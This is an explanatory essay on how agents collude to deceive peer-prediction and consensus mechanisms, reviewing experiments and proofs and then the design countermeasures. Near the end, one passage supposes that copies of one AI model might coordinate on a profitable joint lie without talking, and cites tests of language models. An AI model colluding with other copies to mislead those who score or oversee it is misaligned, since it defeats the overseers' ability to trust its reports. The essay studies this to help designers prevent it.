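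Agents can coordinate a deception without talking to each other, though talking makes it easier. The workers in Gao and colleagues' study couldn't talk, but nearly half of the groups in one scheme still ended up giving the same uninformative report.

Agents can agree to more deceptions when they can make side payments to each other. *It Takes Two* (2024), a study of peer prediction for people who check blockchain computations, describes a standard in which collusion succeeds if it raises the colluders' combined earnings. Suppose two inspectors each receive a $1 fee. A seller offers the first inspector $2 more if both overstate, and a buyer offers the second $1 more if both are honest. If they are honest, the first earns $1 and the second earns $2. If they lie, the first earns $3 and the second earns $1. Their interests conflict, but they earn $4 in total by lying and only $3 by being honest.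 If they lie and the first inspector gives the second $1.50, both earn more than they would by being honest.

Agents who talk after seeing the evidence can coordinate on a subtler deception. Yan's two analysts could compare their signals and both report whatever the senior one saw. Their reports would always match, so each would earn 1 instead of 2/3. The board would still learn the senior analyst's signal, but it would wrongly invest whenever only that signal was high, which happens one time in six. Always reporting "high" would mislead it two times in three. *It Takes Two* notes that collusion is harder to prevent when the colluders pool their observations.

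### When the same agents meet again

Shops that promise to match a rival's price may rely on customers to tell them what the rival charges. *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents* (Han and Leal, 2024) tested a more general version of this arrangement. Participants at McMaster University played 16 paid rounds in fixed groups of two bidders and two agents.

In each round, each bidder offered the agents two payment schedules, A and B. After seeing the rival's schedules, a bidder could keep their own or replace both with a single new schedule. The agents saw the final offers and told each bidder whether the rival had replaced theirs. A bidder who had kept the original schedules paid according to A if both agents said no and B if both said yes. If the agents disagreed, that bidder paid them nothing. When B was more generous, both agents could gain by falsely telling that bidder the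 rival had switched, but if only one lied, that bidder paid neither.

The 34 groups with usable data sent 724 pairs of reports that could affect pay. Both reports were true in 67.3% of pairs, both were false in 6.6%, and the agents disagreed in the other 26.1%. About 80% of individual reports were true. Each question had only one possible false answer, so K was 1 from the start. By the formula, an agent who knew only this average should have lied only if the lie paid about four times as much as the truth. The schedules usually differed much less than that, and when one agent lied, the partner also lied only about a third of the time.

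As the session went on, agents disagreed less often and told joint lies more often. Han and Leal estimate that, if both agents had always had a reason to lie, the average probability of a joint lie would have risen from about 9% in the first round to just under 20% in the last. The upward trend is somewhat uncertain because the estimated effect of an extra round is only about twice its standard error.

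Groups varied widely around the average. By the last round, the predicted probability was nearly 40% in many groups but below 5% in some of the mostly truthful ones. Six groups sent only true reports, and most groups never matched on a lie.

Han and Leal think that agents were mainly learning about their partners. An agent who discovers that the other always tells the truth has no reason to lie, however generous schedule B is, so one committed truth-teller can keep a pair honest. About 29% of agents never lied. If agents were paired at random, about half of all pairs would include at least one of them, although some may have stayed honest only because their partners did. When both agents were willing to lie, each still had to guess when the other would try it. Several groups gave up after failed attempts, while others kept trying. Agents in groups that never matched on a lie earned about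 8% more than those in groups that matched at least once.

Participants kept the same partners throughout, so the experiment can't separate learning about a partner from learning about the game. It does show that repetition can push q in either direction. After a few rounds of honesty or successful lying, it becomes safer to continue the same way.

### When does experience lead to truth?

How the designer pays agents also affects what they learn. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents who judge a long series of tasks under the correlated agreement mechanism. On each task, an agent sees a 0 or a 1. It gains 1 if its report matches its partner's report on that task and loses 1 if it matches the partner's report on the previous task. The agent can report what it saw, report the opposite, always report 1 or always report 0.

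After each task, each agent works out what all four options would have earned, adds this to a running total for each, and leans towards the option with the highest total. Feng and colleagues prove that two such agents will almost certainly end up either both reporting honestly or both reporting the opposite. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that always reports 1 gains when its partner reports 1, then loses the same amount on the next task. These amounts cancel out, so the total for this option never rises above 1 or falls below −1. The same holds for always reporting 0.
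2. The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to zero, so whenever one of them is behind, the other is ahead.
3. If one agent is mostly honest and the other mostly reverses its reports, they usually disagree. Both options lose ground until one of the agents changes.
4. Once both are mostly honest, or both mostly reverse, that option keeps earning more, so they choose it more and more often.

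This process removes the uninformative equilibria but not the relabelling equilibrium. Honesty and reversal earn the same payments, so learners with no initial leaning are about equally likely to settle on either. Agents who start by taking the words literally are more likely to settle on honesty, so the words' ordinary meaning still affects which equilibrium they reach.

The proof assumes that the tasks are independent and similar, that there are only two signals, and that the agents' signals tend to agree. It also assumes a fixed learning rule that depends only on the running totals. A weaker assumption, common in work on learning, is that agents have "no regret", meaning that in the long run they earn at least as much on average as they would have by always choosing the best single option. Feng and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to guarantee truthful play under any rule that bases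 payments on a fixed number of recent tasks.

Under correlated agreement, two agents who alternate between 1 and 0 in step always match each other's report on the same task and never match each other's report on the previous task, so each earns 1 every time. Honest agents with signals like those of Yan's analysts would earn only 1/6. The alternating agents' reports contain no information, but the agents have no regret, because none of the four options would have done better against an alternating partner.

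Feng and colleagues also simulated several learning rules, running each 400 times for 800 rounds. All of them led to joint honesty or joint reversal, including one rule that the proof doesn't cover. Both agents in a pair always used the same rule, so the simulations don't test pairs with different rules. Human learners did worse in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but most of those workers faced payments that kept rewarding a constant answer.

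### When one lie stands out and pays more

People can coordinate on a lie without talking or learning if everyone can see which lie would pay. In *Truth by Consensus*, Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024) studied witnesses who all see the same event but have no trusted record of it, so payments can depend only on their reports. Suppose the rule for deciding what happened treats all witnesses alike, treats both possible answers alike, and never counts an extra vote for an answer against it. Then, by May's theorem (1952), the rule must be a simple majority vote.

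Now suppose each witness has bet on heads or tails, and the majority's report settles the bets. A witness's report matters to her only if it decides the vote, and then she wants the side she bet on to win. So whatever the coin showed, she never does worse by reporting that side. If everyone does this, the official result is whichever side more witnesses bet on, and it matches the coin only by chance.

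Paying witnesses a little extra for siding with the majority creates equilibria in which everyone reports heads, or everyone reports tails, regardless of the coin. Everyone reporting the coin correctly is also an equilibrium, but the payments don't favour it. Camera and colleagues conclude that a consensus process can't guarantee the truth when witnesses have a stake in the answer.

They tested this "consensus game" with 120 students at Chapman University, in eight sessions of 15. In each trial, everyone saw the same picture of one side of a coin and privately reported heads or tails. There were three parts, each with 16 trials:

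- **Part 1.** Students earned $6 if they sided with the majority in every trial and $1 otherwise.
- **Part 2.** Each student had a label, heads or tails, and could see how many others had each label. They earned $6 if the majority's report matched their own label and $1 if it didn't.
- **Part 3.** A matching label was worth $1 less than in Part 2, but students earned $1 extra for siding with the majority.

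In most trials of Parts 2 and 3, two-thirds of a group had one label and the rest had the other. In the remaining trials, everyone had the same label. Half the sessions used groups of three in these parts. Nobody saw the results of Parts 2 and 3 until the end, so students couldn't learn from each other's choices. The table shows how often the majority reported the coin correctly.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 15 |
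|---|---|---|
| Part 1: nobody gains from a particular answer | not tested | 100% |
| Part 2: most gain from the truth | 97% | 100% |
| Part 2: most gain from a lie | 27% | 16% |
| Part 3: most gain from the truth | 100% | 100% |
| Part 3: most gain from a lie | 13% | 0% |

Part 1 of the experiment closely resembles the case of the two inspectors with no outside interests. The students would have earned just as much if they had all reported the opposite of the coin, but 82% never made a false report. Once most of a group could gain from a lie, the labels predicted others' reports better than the coin did. Students lied about 80% of the time when their own label favored a lie and most of their group had the same label.

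In theory, a group can still arrive at the truth if enough of its members always tell it. Camera and colleagues calculate that if a share η of the group gains from a lie, the share who always tell the truth must exceed 1 − 1/(2η). This threshold is 25% when two-thirds gain from lying and 50% when everyone does. Only 7 of the 120 students were honest in every trial.

The extra dollar in Part 3 made the truth less likely to win. In a group of 15 where ten students gained from a lie, the truth needed eight votes. In Part 2, it averaged about 6.7 votes, with 4.5 from the five students who gained from the truth and 2.2 from the other ten, and it won about a fifth of these trials. In Part 3, about half of the five students who wanted the truth to win lied anyway to side with the majority. The average fell to about 4.6 votes, and the truth never won. These five students had no bonus for lying, but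 the others' bonus changed what they expected the others to report. A rise in g for some agents therefore lowered q for the rest.

Joint lies were much more common here than among Han and Leal's agents, probably because lying was safer. An agent who lied alone in their experiment lost the pay for that report, while a student who lied alone in Part 2 of the consensus game lost nothing. The students could also immediately see who else would gain from the lie.

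### How many agents must agree?

The labels coordinated a whole group at once, which may be why groups of 15 lied about as often as groups of three. When colluders have to recruit each other, the number they need matters more. An ordinary equilibrium guarantees only that no one can gain by deviating alone. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han and Tao, 2025) examines how large a group must be before it can gain by deviating together. A strategy is k-strong if no group of up to k agents can switch to a plan that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off.

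In their example, each of 100 workers sees a high or low signal, and two-thirds of signals are high. A worker with a high signal thinks there is an 80% chance that another worker's signal is also high, while a worker with a low signal thinks there is a 60% chance that another's is also low. Each worker is paid the average of the following Brier scores over the other 99 workers.

| Own report | Other worker reports high | Other worker reports low |
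|---|---|---|
| High | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Low | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone is honest, each worker earns 0.627 on average. Now suppose k workers agree, before seeing anything, always to report "high". A member of this group earns 0.92 from each fellow member but only 0.52 on average from each honest worker. The pact therefore pays when

[0.92(k − 1) + 0.52(100 − k)]/99 > 0.627.

A group needs at least 28 members to gain. A pact always to report "low" would need 81, because that report conflicts with honest workers' reports more often. The required number also grows with the workforce. With ten workers, four would be enough.

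This calculation averages over high and low signals, so it suits workers who judge a pact before they see their task. In a group of 40, members earn 0.678 on average, but those who see a low signal earn 0.484, less than the 0.520 they would earn if everyone were honest. Han and Tao therefore also consider more cautious workers, who join only if they wouldn't lose with either signal. A pact among such workers needs 45 members.

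The same scores determine whether members would keep to a pact. If 30 workers agree always to report "high", a member who sees a low signal earns 0.411 by keeping the promise and 0.450 by breaking it. Keeping it is better only in groups of at least 35. Groups of 28 to 33 could therefore profit from a pact but would need trust or punishment to sustain it.

The number of people who must agree to lie is a practical measure of how quickly q falls. One lunchtime conversation between two inspectors can reduce q from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Among 100 workers, recruiting one more liar lowers the share of honest reports by only one percentage point. But Han and Tao calculate their numbers assuming that colluders can't share their signals. They point out that if colluders can, truthful reporting may fail against a group of fixed size, however large the workforce becomes.

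### When agents reason alike

Two agents who have never met may still think of the same lie. Suppose 90% of the inspectors who would lie would report grade 6. An inspector considering that lie would match 90% of liars, so K is effectively 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even though the scale has five wrong grades. With a bonus equal to the fee, the confidence needed for honesty rises from 29% to 64%.

Similar agents can also predict each other's honest answers more easily, since they tend to read a vague question in the same way. Similarity does the most harm when lying together has a higher payoff than telling the truth. An inspector who was sure that, whatever she concluded, her colleague would conclude the same would compare a payoff of 1 if both are honest with 1 + g if both lie. This reasoning is invalid in standard game theory because her choice doesn't cause his. But two agents who both reason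 this way would lie, and each would have predicted the other correctly.

This condition could matter for copies of one AI model, though the available evidence is indirect. The language models that answered questions like Schelling's coordinated better with each other than with people on some tasks, but none of them had a reason to agree on a lie. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, copies of one model that were told to deceive didn't all settle on the same profitable lie.

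### What can a designer do about it?

The most direct response is to keep the agents apart. Han and Tao suggest assigning tasks at random and allowing only a short time to answer, perhaps 30 seconds. This makes it hard for agents to share what they have seen, but they can still agree in advance to always say "high". Hurried judgements are also noisier, which makes an uninformative answer more attractive.

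A designer can also communicate with each agent privately. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) prove that competing designers can sometimes guarantee themselves a higher payoff by telling agents different things about how their mechanisms work. Their result concerns threats from rival designers, so it supports using private communication against colluding inspectors only by analogy. A modest version would list the grades in a different order on each inspector's form. Two inspectors who both ticked the first box would then usually disagree, while two who reported the true grade would still match. Greater secrecy could backfire, because an honest inspector relies on knowing that her colleague has the same question and the same reason to answer truthfully.

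Random matching keeps pairs from developing a private understanding, so it should stop K from shrinking through shared experience. Han and Leal didn't test this, but their results suggest it could help. Random matching would also remove the shared experience that helped some of their pairs settle on honesty, and it can't prevent a convention from spreading through a whole population. Sefton and Yavaş's students met a new opponent every round, and nearly all of them still came to make the same choices in the shortest version of the colour game. Random matching also wouldn't help much in situations like the consensus game, where people lied together without any feedback.

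Choosing agents with different interests affects g. Witnesses with no stake are the best choice, since the students in Part 1 of the consensus game always established the truth. Camera and colleagues draw the same lesson and question letting companies pay the agencies that rate them. If neutral witnesses are unavailable, a panel with evenly divided interests is next best, because a few honest people can then decide the vote. Such a panel shouldn't also pay its members for agreeing, as even $1 was enough to turn many students against the side they wanted to win. But without that payment, members have no reward for the effort of finding out the truth, and opposed interests can make it harder for a pair of agents to agree on anything.

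Another option is to make a failed lie expensive. Han and Leal attribute much of the honesty in their experiment to the rule that conflicting reports earned nothing. Honest agents also lost money under this rule, because about one in six true reports was paired with a false one. The bidders could reduce the temptation to lie by making schedule B only slightly more generous than A, and the typical gap between their offers was small. But with a small gap, the agents' reports hardly change their pay, which limits what a bidder can do with the information. Changing the scoring rule may help less. In Han and Tao's example, replacing the Brier rule with the logarithmic one raises the size of the smallest group that can profit from deception only from 28 to 29.

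A designer can also reward someone for exposing the lie, as Yan's board does by letting other staff propose a different rule. Yan proves that giving an agent extra information about other agents, such as the hint that lets the chief executive break the relabelling equilibrium, never makes it easier to keep that agent honest. It may make it harder, because the agent can tailor a lie to what it knows. Yan therefore gives such hints only to people for whom honesty is best whatever the others report. The approach also depends on the informant caring about the firm's decision, and it requires that the analysts can't buy the informant's silence with a share of their gains. No experiment has yet tested the approach on people.
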